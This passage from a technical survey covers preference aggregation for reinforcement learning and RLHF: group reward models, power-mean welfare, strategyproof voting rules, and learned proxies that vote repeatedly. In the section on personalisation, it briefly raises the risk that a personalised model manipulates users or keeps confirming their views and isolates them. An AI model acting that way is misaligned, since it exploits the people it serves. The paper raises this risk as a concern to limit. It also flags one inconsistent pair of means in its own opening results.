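| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.165 | 0.146 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.747 | 0.585 | 0.553 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.481 | 0.364 |

The largest effect was on the worst-off users of Walker2d, which fits the idea that the leak protects small groups. But the same results include a variant with a geometric mean of 0.421 and an arithmetic mean of 0.413. A geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so at least one of these means must be wrong, and the smaller differences may not be reliable.

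The advantage of grouping users depends on how many labels each person gives. On Hopper, PREC did much better than individual models when users gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels each, the individual models had the highest mean and geometric mean. The single pooled model did comparatively well for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but its result for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user. More data made the disagreement between users clearer, but the pooled model had no way to represent it.

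All the scripted users applied the same standard for "good". Two real people may rank clips identically even though one approves of most of them and the other of very few, and PREC could put them in different groups. PREC may also fail to give a small minority its own reward function. It fits everyone's labels together, so when K is small, separating two large groups may improve the fit more than separating out a small one.

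### Shared values with different weights

Groups can also share part of their reward functions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people roughly agree on what each value means but disagree about its importance. The program learns one reward function per value that everybody shares, and each group has its own weights on those functions. People say which of two behaviours is better by each value and which they prefer overall.

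One test used 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights on two values, professionalism and saving lives at all costs. A version fitted to a fixed set of comparisons reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' held-out preferences. A second version, which also collected comparisons of behaviour produced during training, reproduced 96.8%.

This difference was modest, but the resulting policies differed much more. The researchers measured how much utility is lost by being limited to the learned policies, under whichever weights make that loss greatest. This loss averaged 46.7 for the first version and 0.17 for the second. The first version's reward functions were fairly accurate on the recorded behaviour but wrong about the new behaviour that policies learned by maximising them.

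### One policy for the worst-off group

These two methods give each group its own policy. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models, also learns reward functions for groups but trains one policy for everybody. It trains that policy to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group. According to Chhan and colleagues, methods of this kind often require the number of groups in advance and typically offer no choice about how to balance the groups.

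Maximising the minimum group reward prevents a large group from outweighing a small one, but it can leave the large group much worse off. Suppose 90% of people get 0.9 from policy A and 0.5 from policy B, while the other 10% get 0.3 from A and 0.4 from B. The rule selects B. The minority gains 0.1, the majority loses 0.4, and the mean falls from 0.84 to 0.49. The rule also assumes that the groups' rewards are on a common scale, since otherwise there is no fact about which group is worst off.

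### Power means

The sum, the Nash product and the minimum belong to one family. For positive returns x₁ to x_N, the *power mean* with parameter *p* is

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p)/N)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the power mean of the returns is their ordinary mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the Nash product with a fallback of zero. As *p* falls towards −∞, it approaches the lowest return.

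For example, one policy gives two people returns of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The power mean of the first policy is 5 when *p* is 1, 4 when *p* is 1/2, 3 when *p* is 0, and 1 as *p* approaches −∞. The power mean of the second is always 4. So the unequal policy is better when *p* is above 1/2, and the equal one when *p* is below it.

The choice of *p* determines how quickly a person's priority falls as their return rises. A small gain for someone with return *x* counts in proportion to x^(*p* − 1), so in the unequal policy, a gain for the poorer person counts the same as an equal gain for the richer person when *p* is 1, three times as much when *p* is 1/2, and nine times as much when *p* is 0.

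### A few policies for every value of *p*

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, propose showing decision-makers a small *portfolio* of policies instead of asking them to choose *p* first. For any *p* from −∞ to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve a share α of the highest possible welfare. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with *p* = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people.
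2. Find the best policy for this *p* and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search by repeated halving for a higher *p* up to which this policy still guarantees a share α.
4. Move to that value and repeat until *p* reaches 1.

At the starting value of *p*, the power mean is at most 1/α times the lowest return, so the first policy also covers every lower *p*. With 12 people and an α of 0.9, the starting value is about −24.

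The third step works because a power mean never falls as *p* rises. If the current policy's welfare at one value of *p* is at least α times the best possible welfare at a higher value, then its welfare at every value in between is also at least α times the best possible at that value.

If every reward lies between two positive limits and the higher limit is κ times the lower, the portfolio needs on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α) policies. This is because the best possible welfare can rise by at most a factor of κ over the range of *p*, and each additional policy accounts for a rise by a factor of at least 1/√α. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the portfolio needs fewer than 90 policies, however many people there are.

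Like the Nash product, the bound depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 100 to rewards that run from 1 to 100 reduces κ from 100 to about 2, so a much smaller set of policies is enough to meet the guarantee. But it also makes everyone's returns look nearly equal, which weakens the priority that a power mean gives to the worst-off.

The researchers tested the algorithm on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, health workers' calls to mothers in India, and a taxi serving four routes. The table gives the share of the best possible welfare at the value of *p* on a grid where that share is lowest. The version that needs less computation picks each new *p* where the existing portfolio seems weakest, and trains only one policy for each slot in the portfolio. The last column shows how many times the main algorithm had to find a best policy.

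| Problem | Portfolio size | Main algorithm | Cheaper version | Random values of *p* | Optimisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.885 | 0.647 | 2 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.888 | 43 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 2 |
| Health calls | 5 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 30 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 44 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 118 |
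| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 144 |

For the health calls, a single policy achieved more than 92% of the best possible welfare for every *p*, so people who disagree about *p* could accept the same policy with little loss of welfare. For disaster aid, the algorithm's single policy fell much further short of the best possible welfare. The taxi portfolio with eight policies missed its target of 0.9, which can happen because the guarantee assumes exact optimisation and reinforcement learning only approximates it. In all three problems, the algorithm chose from a finite set of policies that the researchers had already trained, so the figures don't account for better policies outside that set.

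Someone still has to choose a policy from the portfolio. For the health programme, the researchers produced three policies and showed how each affected people of different ages and levels of education. Staff could then compare those effects without needing an opinion about *p*.

### Learning the weights by asking

Someone who can't state a formula for fairness may still recognise a good compromise. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, use such judgements to set the weights in a sum of reward functions. Their method first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It divides each function by the size of the return that a policy imitating that expert achieves, to keep the scales manageable. It then repeats these steps:

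1. Train the policy on the weighted sum of rewards, using the current average estimate of the weights.
2. From the behaviour seen during training, choose two examples whose comparison should rule out as many possible weights as possible.
3. Ask a person which example is better.
4. Update the probabilities of the possible weights with a Bradley-Terry model.

In the first test, an agent could save six people in a burning building or spend time at a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge always preferred saving more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 answers from the judge, the agent trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A standard method that learned one reward function from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 answers. But MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting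 the fire, so the difference in the number of answers exaggerates its advantage.

The second test involved two experts who disagreed about whether to help people or clean tiles, though both avoided breaking vases. The researchers trained the agent on the two learned reward functions and had the judge always prefer the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the weights can't be negative and so no combination of the two functions could reward something both experts avoided. This protection disappeared when the researchers added a reward for delivering packages, with no penalty for breaking vases. The agent then broke more vases as that reward's weight rose.

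MORAL finds the compromise that one judge prefers. Different judges might choose different weights, and combining their answers would again require aggregating preferences, although over only a few weights instead of a whole reward function. The tests used only simulated answers, so they don't show how consistently real people judge such compromises.

### Fairness before or after averaging

A policy that acts over time can be fair on average without being fair on any one occasion. Suppose Ana and Ben each want a prize worth 1, and a policy awards it by coin toss. Each has an expected return of 0.5, but every toss leaves one of them with 0. A second policy gives each of them 0.4 for certain.

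| Policy | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss is better if we average over outcomes first and then find the worst-off person, but the second policy is better if we find the worst-off person in each outcome and then average. The same choice of order arises for every power mean with *p* below 1. When *p* is 1, averaging over people and then outcomes gives the same result as the reverse.

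Kim, Moondra and colleagues associate averaging first with policies that run many times, and averaging last with cases where a single run matters. The length of a run can therefore change which policy is better. If Ana and Ben toss a coin for a prize every day for 100 days, the person with fewer prizes gets 46 on average. The policy that gives each of them 0.4 a day gives each only 40, so the coin toss is now better whether we average first or last.

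Averaging last can reject a policy that everybody prefers, just as ranking by the expected product of utilities can. Averaging first can make a plan unstable. If the coin gives Ana the prize, Ben's expected return is 0, and a program that applied the same rule again would choose another toss. To carry out the original plan, the program has to record that Ben already had his chance.

Averaging last also requires memory, but for a different reason. Suppose a policy must give one indivisible prize to one of two people on each of two days. The fairest policy gives the second prize to whoever missed the first. The second day may otherwise be identical to the first, so a policy that sees only the current state can't follow this rule. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, but the lower of the two people's final totals is not a sum of per-step rewards. Researchers therefore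 need specialised algorithms or must include each person's running total in the state.

### People who discount the future differently

Even a plain weighted sum can require memory when some people are more patient than others. Suppose a thermostat must be set each day to either Ana's or Ben's favourite temperature, and the person whose favourite is chosen gets a reward of 1. Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6. If Ben's weight is 2 and Ana's is 1, *t* days from now his temperature contributes 2 · 0.6^*t* to the sum and hers contributes 0.9^*t*. His contribution is larger today and tomorrow, and hers on every later day.

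The best plan therefore uses Ben's setting for two days and Ana's from then on. The building hasn't changed on the third day, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't explain the switch. If the program recalculated each morning with the original weights, it would treat every day as the first and never use Ana's setting.

Ignoring the date also misses a chance for both people to gain. The plan is worth 1.6 to Ben and 8.1 to Ana. A policy that picked a setting with the same probabilities every day would have to choose Ben's setting 64% of the time to give him 1.6, leaving Ana with 3.6.

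Silviu Pitis proved a general version of this result in 2023. Under a set of plausible axioms, if people's discount factors may differ, their reward functions can't always be combined into one that depends only on the current state and action. The combined reward has to depend on the past too. The extra memory can be small, because the program only needs to track how each person's weight has changed. In the thermostat example, Ana's weight relative to Ben's grows by half every day.

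This gives the most patient person more and more influence. After 20 days, Ana's weight is more than 1,600 times Ben's. The plan is efficient by the standards they had at the start, but Ben may not accept it once his two days are over. PREC avoids the issue by training all its policies with a discount factor of 0.99, so it can't represent differences in patience.

### People who make different predictions

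Weights can also change when people disagree about what will happen. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of a mild winter and Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. They must decide who will control the thermostat, and each values control at 1. A coin toss gives each an expected value of 0.5. If Ana instead gets control in a mild winter and Ben in a cold one, she expects 0.8 and he expects 0.7, so both prefer this to the coin toss.

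Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell analysed this kind of agreement for sequential decisions in 2018. A Pareto-efficient policy can maximise a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Each person's utility in the outcomes that follow an observation is multiplied by the probability they gave to that observation, so the policy then acts as if it had multiplied their weight by that probability. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, her share of the total weight is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, after a mild winter, and his is 78% after a cold one.

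These changes accumulate, so if Ana assigns each of ten observations twice the probability that Ben does, her weight ends up 1,024 times his. Ben accepted this arrangement at the start because he expected his predictions to be better than Ana's.

It is less clear whether a designer should want such a policy. If the true chance of a mild winter is 50%, each person has a 50% chance of control, the same as with a coin toss, so the gain they both expected comes entirely from their disagreement about the weather. The policy also gives the better forecaster more influence over everyone's temperature, although that person's comfort matters no more than anyone else's. A designer could keep the weights fixed by using one shared set of probabilities, but would then reject some agreements that both people want.

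### Giving each person their own policy

Many of these difficulties disappear if Ana and Ben don't have to share a policy. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that combining preferences often makes a model suit an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single model trained for the majority serves the rest badly, even though the model could easily give both groups what they want. Gârbacea therefore describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, in which minorities gain and nobody loses.

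The paper cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones. It also addresses the objection that storing a complete model for every user would be expensive. Developers can instead train a small set of extra parameters for each user, and one existing system serves thousands of such sets on a single graphics processor. Gârbacea accepts that preferences change with mood and context, but takes this as a reason to build models that track context rather than to average across people.

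Other objections are harder to answer. A model that knows what persuades a particular person can manipulate them more effectively, and one that always confirms a person's opinions can isolate them from other views. Gârbacea accepts these risks and proposes limits. Models can personalise style, tone and level of detail, but sensitive topics need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety and the treatment of third parties should be the same for everyone.

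Those common rules still require a collective decision. People disagree about what counts as harm to others and how much risk is acceptable. Gârbacea recommends settling the limits through open deliberation that people can contest. Personalisation leaves fewer questions for a group to answer together, but those may be the most disputed.

For some decisions, people can't each have a separate policy. Each passenger in a self-driving car can choose the temperature, but the distance the car keeps from a cyclist also affects the cyclist. A town can't adopt a different budget for each resident. If every patient waiting for a kidney had a policy that followed their own preferences, each policy might assign the next kidney to a different person, so the hospital would still need a rule for choosing who gets it.

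## Misreporting, and learned proxies that vote repeatedly

A shared decision can give people a reason to misstate what they want. Suppose Ana's favourite thermostat setting is 0.2, Ben's is 0.4 and Clara's is 0.6. Each likes a setting less the farther it is from their favourite, and the thermostat averages the settings they report. Honest reports give 0.4, but Clara can get 0.6 by reporting 1.2. If the thermostat accepts only reports from 0 to 1, she can report 1 and move the result to 0.53.

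Ana then has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction. Without limits on reports, she and Clara can keep answering each other with more extreme reports forever. With the limits, the reports settle at 0 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and 1 for Clara. The average is 0.4 again, and nobody can move it closer to their own favourite by changing their report. Strategic reports don't always produce the same average as honest ones. With favourites of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, honest reports average 0.4, but the stable reports are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33.

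### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and Moulin's medians

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose a rule always selects one option, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any way. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

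Gibbard extended the theorem in 1978 to rules that use chance. He showed that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person or can only choose between two fixed options. One such lottery picks a person at random and chooses their favorite option. Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1990 that the problem remains when preferences are continuous.

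Restricting people's preferences further does help. If options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. Someone whose favourite is above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below the median can only move it farther from their favourite.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that a family of *generalised medians* has this property. With *n* people, we add *n* − 1 fixed points, called *phantom voters*, to the list of favourites and take the median of them all. For favourites of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, phantoms at 0 and 1 give the ordinary median, 0.2. Phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 give 0.33, the same result as strategic averaging. In general, when a rule averages reports between 0 and 1 and people report strategically, the stable result is the median with phantoms at 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on. A designer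 who uses this median directly can therefore get the same result from honest reports.

Learned preference functions may have several peaks, in which case the median no longer guarantees that people can't gain by misreporting. Suppose two people's favourites are 0 and 0.5, and a third person likes 1 best, 0 almost as much, and 0.5 least. If the third person honestly reports 1, the median is 0.5, but falsely reporting 0 moves it to 0, which they prefer.

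### What further dimensions cost

In several dimensions, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if each person's preferences are single-peaked in every coordinate and *separable*, meaning that what they want in one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that, for a broad class of separable preferences, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity chooses each coordinate separately, typically by a generalised median. They also showed that if non-separable preferences are allowed, the only such rules are dictatorships, even if every preference function is quadratic.

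For example, suppose Ana's favourite temperature *x* and brightness *y* are (0, 0), Ben's are (1, 0) and Clara's are (1, 1). Clara mostly wants temperature and brightness to match, so her preference function is −9(*x* − *y*)² − (*x* + *y* − 2)². The median brightness is 0 whatever she reports. If she honestly reports a temperature of 1, the result is (1, 0), which is worth −10 to her. If she reports 0.2 instead, the result is (0.2, 0), which is worth −3.6.

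Lin Zhou proved a broader impossibility result in 1991. If the options form a convex set, people may have any continuous and convex preferences, and the possible outcomes span at least two dimensions, then every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. We have little reason to expect people's preferences to be separable along the arbitrary axes of an embedding.

The geometric median doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, but it isn't strategyproof. People can gain by misreporting the direction of their favourite, though not by exaggerating its distance, because each reported favourite pulls on the median with the same force from any distance. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi et al., 2021) shows that no fixed limit on this gain holds for every group. In a large group, however, the gain is at most a factor that depends on how people's favourites are spread.

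Such a factor arises when the median moves more easily in some directions than in others. For example, if a given pull moves the median four times as far in temperature as in brightness, someone whose distant favourite differs from it in both can exaggerate the difference in temperature and move the median up to 1.25 times as far towards that favourite as an honest report would. If the median moves equally easily in every direction, this advantage disappears.

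### Dividing a fixed total

The coordinate-wise median can also produce something that isn't an option. If three people each want to spend a town's whole budget on a different project, the median amount for each project is zero. The geometric median avoids this because it always lies in the smallest convex region that contains all the reports, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* notes.

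*Moving-phantom rules*, which Rupert Freeman and colleagues introduced in 2019, solve the same problem and are strategyproof for certain preferences. For each project, the rule takes the median of people's proposed shares and *n* + 1 phantom votes, where *n* is the number of people. The phantom votes start at 0 and rise towards 1 until the medians add up to the whole budget.

In one version for three people, the phantoms are at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*, each capped at 1. If each person wants to fund a different project, the median for each project is *t*, so the phantoms stop at *t* = 1/3 and each project gets 1/3. If two people want one project and the third wants another, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

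The guarantee assumes that people measure their loss by adding up the differences between the chosen shares and their favourite ones. That assumption would often be wrong for a policy that divides probability between actions. Suppose Ana values actions A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, Ben wants only B, and Clara wants only C. If all three report honestly, each action gets probability 1/3 and Ana's expected value is 0.63. If she asks for A and B half the time each, the probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and her expected value rises to 0.70.

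### Lying to a reward model

Annotators can influence a pooled reward model in a similar way, because it ranks options by Borda score. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A has 8 Borda points and B has 7. If the two who prefer B claim to like C better than A, A drops to 6 points and B wins. They can change the winner by misreporting only how A compares with C, without exaggerating how much they like B.

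A manipulator may not need to know much about the other votes. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) trained nearly 40,000 neural networks to gain by voting dishonestly. With limited information, the networks manipulated Borda's rule very successfully, but not instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a separate reward model to each person doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In one example, option *a* has features (0.5, 0.5) and option *b* has features (0.75, 0). One person cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, so *a* has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first person answers as if they had weights of (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature,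 the totals become 0.5 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The policy then selects *b*, which gives the first person 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the other person nothing. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest reward across people.

A lie can reduce the group's total value by much more than the liar gains. Suppose four people value option *a* at 0.25 each, and a fifth values option *b* at 0.01. Option *b* also scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. The fifth person can make *b* win by claiming to care strongly about that feature, and the true total then falls from 1 to 0.01.

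### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with *k* people and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the highest possible welfare in the worst case.

Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, which they value at 1. They all value the same second choice at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, but choosing any one person's favourite gives a total of about 1. A strategyproof rule can also choose between two fixed options, but if there are enough options, those two will usually be worth almost nothing. More data doesn't help, because the proof applies even when the method has everyone's exact reported preferences.

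To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a policy can set the average of each feature independently within fixed limits. The possible averages then form a box. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each person's weights separately from their comparisons, using a Bradley-Terry model.
2. Find the range of weights that is consistent with each person's answers.
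3. Consider every coordinate-wise median that weights from these ranges could produce.
4. Choose the policy with the highest guaranteed return across all those medians.

With exact weights, this method is strategyproof. When each feature can vary independently between two limits, the best policy sets it to its upper limit if its median weight is positive and to its lower limit if the median is negative. With an odd number of people and no zero weights, this is a majority vote on the direction of each feature, so people gain nothing by exaggerating or reversing their preferences.

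Errors in the estimated weights can change the sign of a median, so a person can sometimes gain a little by lying. If *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per person, the possible gain is on the order of κ√(*d*/*n*). The factor κ is smaller when the comparisons provide more information about every policy that might result. Standard methods need good data only about the best policy, but limiting the gain from lying also requires data about the very different policies that a lie could lead to.

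The welfare loss is at most on the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *ck*√(*d*/*n*), where *c* depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of people, *k*, grows. The second comes from estimation error. It grows with *k* if *n*, the number of questions each person answers, stays fixed. For a fixed *c*, it vanishes only if *n* grows faster than *k*².

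The first part of the bound is also too optimistic. Its proof relies on the claim that the median weight approaches the mean as the group grows, if the weights have a thin-tailed distribution. This is true for symmetric distributions, but not in general. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median stays at 0.1 and the mean at −0.34, however many people take part. The method then raises the feature, although lowering it would increase total welfare. The same loss occurs when pooled comparisons let a majority's weak preference outweigh a minority's strong one.

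The box assumption is also demanding, because it requires each dimension to vary independently of the others. The possible probabilities of three actions form a triangle instead of a box, since raising one must lower another. Similarly, adding detail to a text usually makes it longer. Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical.

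### Proxies instead of honest voters

The commentator who doubted the Bradley-Terry method proposed using strategic voting instead of preventing it. A program would learn each person's preferences and create a proxy agent to represent them. The proxies would then vote repeatedly, adjusting their votes in response to the results, until there was a clear winner. The commentator hoped that the outcome would depend less on the flaws of any one voting rule.

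People already vote repeatedly, for example in committees that take straw votes and in online polls that let them change their answers (Meir, 2017, *Iterative Voting*). The proposal relied on a study of simple Q-learning agents, which estimate the reward from each possible vote by trial and error. That study was probably *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting* (Liekah, 2023), because the learning strategies match. Later papers date this master's thesis to 2019.

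Liekah built on Perotto, Airiau and Grandi (2016), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, which the same researchers published in a later version in 2017. In their simulations, everyone votes at once, the option with the most votes wins, and voters see only the winner. A voter's reward is 1 if their first choice wins, 1/2 for their second, 1/4 for their third and so on. After voting for *c*, a voter updates their estimate of its value:

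Q(*c*) ← 0.1 · reward + 0.9 · Q(*c*).

The best strategy they tested starts each estimate at the voter's own value for that option and always votes for the option with the highest estimate. Suppose two people rank the options A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B is the Condorcet winner, but A and C each get two votes and B gets one. If ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet, A wins.

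The two people who voted for C get only 1/4, so their estimate for C falls from 1 towards 0.25. After 11 rounds it is 0.485, below their estimate of 0.5 for B, so they switch to B, which wins with three votes. No one switches again, so the group has found the Condorcet winner without anyone revealing a full ranking.

Perotto and colleagues averaged their results over 10,000 random sets of preferences, in which some voters shared the same ranking. They tested nine voters with seven options and three voters with 15 options. The share of cases in which the Condorcet winner, if there was one, won rose by about 15–20% over the first 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, then levelled off. It ended about 5% higher than under Borda's rule and 3% higher than when voters changed their votes one at a time.

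The learners did better by Borda score than a single round of voting, but worse than Borda's rule. Their winner was on average 1.94 places below the top of a voter's ranking, compared with 1.7 under Borda's rule. Strategies that experimented more at the start did worse, because everyone's random votes made the results hard to learn from.

### Liekah's experiment

Liekah studied ballots with several yes-or-no questions, where the majority decides each question separately. This can produce the result that everybody likes least. Suppose three people's favourite answers are yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, and all three rank yes-yes-yes last. Two of the three vote yes on each question, so yes-yes-yes wins.

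Each agent chose from 8 complete ballots when there were three questions, 16 when there were four and 64 when there were six. The simulations used 3, 5 or 15 agents, ran for 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 500 games. Liekah measured success by the average Borda score of the winning set of answers. In the example, yes-yes-yes scores 0 out of 7, while yes-no-yes scores 6.

The agents followed one of two main strategies. With *ε-greedy*, an agent usually chose the ballot with the highest estimated reward, but picked one at random 10% of the time. With *upper confidence bound* (UCB), it added a bonus to the estimate for ballots it had rarely tried. Liekah also tested two kinds of reward, one that fell by equal steps down an agent's ranking and one that halved with each step.

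With three agents and three questions, UCB did better with equal steps, while ε-greedy learned much faster with halving rewards. With three agents and six questions, ε-greedy improved the result considerably with equal steps, but halving rewards produced little improvement. In a comparison on four questions, agents that never experimented got stuck with a poor result.

Both kinds of reward represent the same rankings, so the group's success depended on more than what people preferred. With UCB, even the units of the rewards matter. The bonus for a rarely tried ballot is √(ln *t*/N), where *t* is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried that ballot. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten makes this bonus smaller relative to the rewards, so their proxy experiments less. The arbitrary scale of a learned reward model could therefore affect the outcome, even though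 the votes have no scale.

### When repeated voting settles

Most theoretical results assume that voters change their votes one at a time, each making the change that most improves the immediate result. Koolyk et al. (2017), in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, summarise the findings for rules that give points according to rank. Among these rules, the process is guaranteed to settle only when each person votes for one option or against one option. They also examined the main rules that don't use such points and found that none guarantees that the process will settle.

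Even with one vote each, the process may never settle if people move simultaneously. Suppose two people always vote for D, a third ranks the options B, C, D, a fourth ranks them C, B, D, and ties go to the earlier letter. At first the third and fourth people vote for their favourites, so D wins with two votes to one each for B and C. Either of them could defeat D by switching to the other's favourite. If both switch at once, they swap votes and D wins again, and this can repeat indefinitely. If they take turns, the first to switch makes the other's favourite win.

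Perotto and colleagues' learning rule doesn't solve this problem. Both voters become discouraged at the same rate, switch after 11 rounds, and then keep swapping, so D always wins. Random experiments could break the pattern, but the choice between B and C would then depend on chance.

Even when the process settles, the result may be arbitrary. In Condorcet's example, three people rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Under the same learning rule, the first round is a three-way tie. If A wins the tie, the person who ranks A last eventually switches to C, and C wins from then on. If B wins the tie, the final winner is A, and if C wins it, the final winner is B. The tie-breaking rule therefore decides the outcome, even though the votes appear to.

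An outcome can also be stable because nobody can change it alone. If five people all vote for an option they all dislike, one person switching their vote doesn't change the result. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained deep-learning agents to vote in elections with several winners. When the agents were uncertain, they settled on simple strategies that were stable and fair but often bad for total welfare.

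### Experiments with public budgets

Researchers have also tested learning agents on *participatory budgeting*, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a town's budget. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (Majumdar and Pournaras, 2023) used data from three Polish districts, with 50 to 100 agents and up to 90 affordable bundles of projects. At each step, agents told randomly chosen others which bundle had the highest reward so far, until they all agreed on one.

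The researchers measured compromise as one minus the overlap between a voter's preferred bundle and the chosen one, so lower is better. They measured unfairness as the variation in compromise between voters, relative to the average compromise. *Greedy* selection funds the most popular projects that still fit the budget. *Equal shares* gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend, and *Phragmén's method* also aims to represent groups in proportion to their size.

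| Method | Compromise | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Equal shares | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Phragmén's method | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Greedy | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The agents reached a consensus, but on average it was farther from voters' preferences than the result of any other method, and slightly less fair than the results of equal shares and Phragmén's method. In one district, it usually spent only 40–45% of the budget.

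Some of the agreement also came from how the rewards were designed. An agent's reward for a bundle depended on the bundle's cost and on which kinds of project the district had proposed and funded in the past, not on the voter's preferences. Each voter's ballot determined only where their agent started. The agents therefore learned a shared regional reward, which makes consensus much easier to reach than it would be among proxies with different rewards.

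In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025) modelled 1,703 voters in Aarau, Switzerland, and 1,494 in Toulouse, France, as agents, each with its own preferences and network. In Aarau, each voter could divide ten tokens among 33 projects, which allows about 1.47 billion ballots. Each network therefore chose a project for each token separately, so it needed only 330 outputs.

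An agent was rewarded when a project it had voted for won and served a cause its voter favoured, such as public transport or the environment. The table shows the average number of winning projects a voter had voted for, and how unequal this number was across voters.

| Election and rule | Average share, actual voters | Average share, agents | Gini, actual voters | Gini, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
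| Aarau, equal shares | 16.9% | 31.1% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Aarau, greedy | 27.8% | 36.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Toulouse, equal shares | 9.9% | 23.6% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Toulouse, greedy | 14.6% | 25.0% | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The agents did this mainly by moving their tokens to cheaper projects. Adams and colleagues see this as a way to reach fairer compromises, but the measure favours agents that vote for likely winners. An agent gets credit if it gives up on its favourite project and backs a popular one, but not if its favourite wins without its vote. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect better predictions of the winners rather than better projects.

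The researchers also guessed people's preferences, assuming that each person favoured every cause served by any project they had voted for. The researchers acknowledge that this is crude. Someone might vote for a playground for the children's facilities and not care about its effect on public space.

### Proxies on a continuum

None of these experiments lets agents choose from a continuum. On a continuum, a proxy can't keep a separate estimate for every setting, and votes for exact favourites would rarely coincide. A designer could offer a short list of proposals, but the outcome would then depend on who drew up the list. Choosing each dimension separately, as Adams and colleagues' agents chose each token, keeps the number of outputs small but makes it harder to learn which combinations work well.

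Proxies could instead vote on proposed changes to the current policy, but in two or more dimensions, majority preferences could cycle and the voting might never settle. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to reach a particular equilibrium, whereas independent learners may settle on any outcome or fail to settle.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies when proxies vote repeatedly, because the whole process, from what people tell their proxies to the final decision, is a voting rule. If the process always produces a single result, at least three results are possible, and people may have any preferences, then it must either be a dictatorship or give someone a reason to lie.

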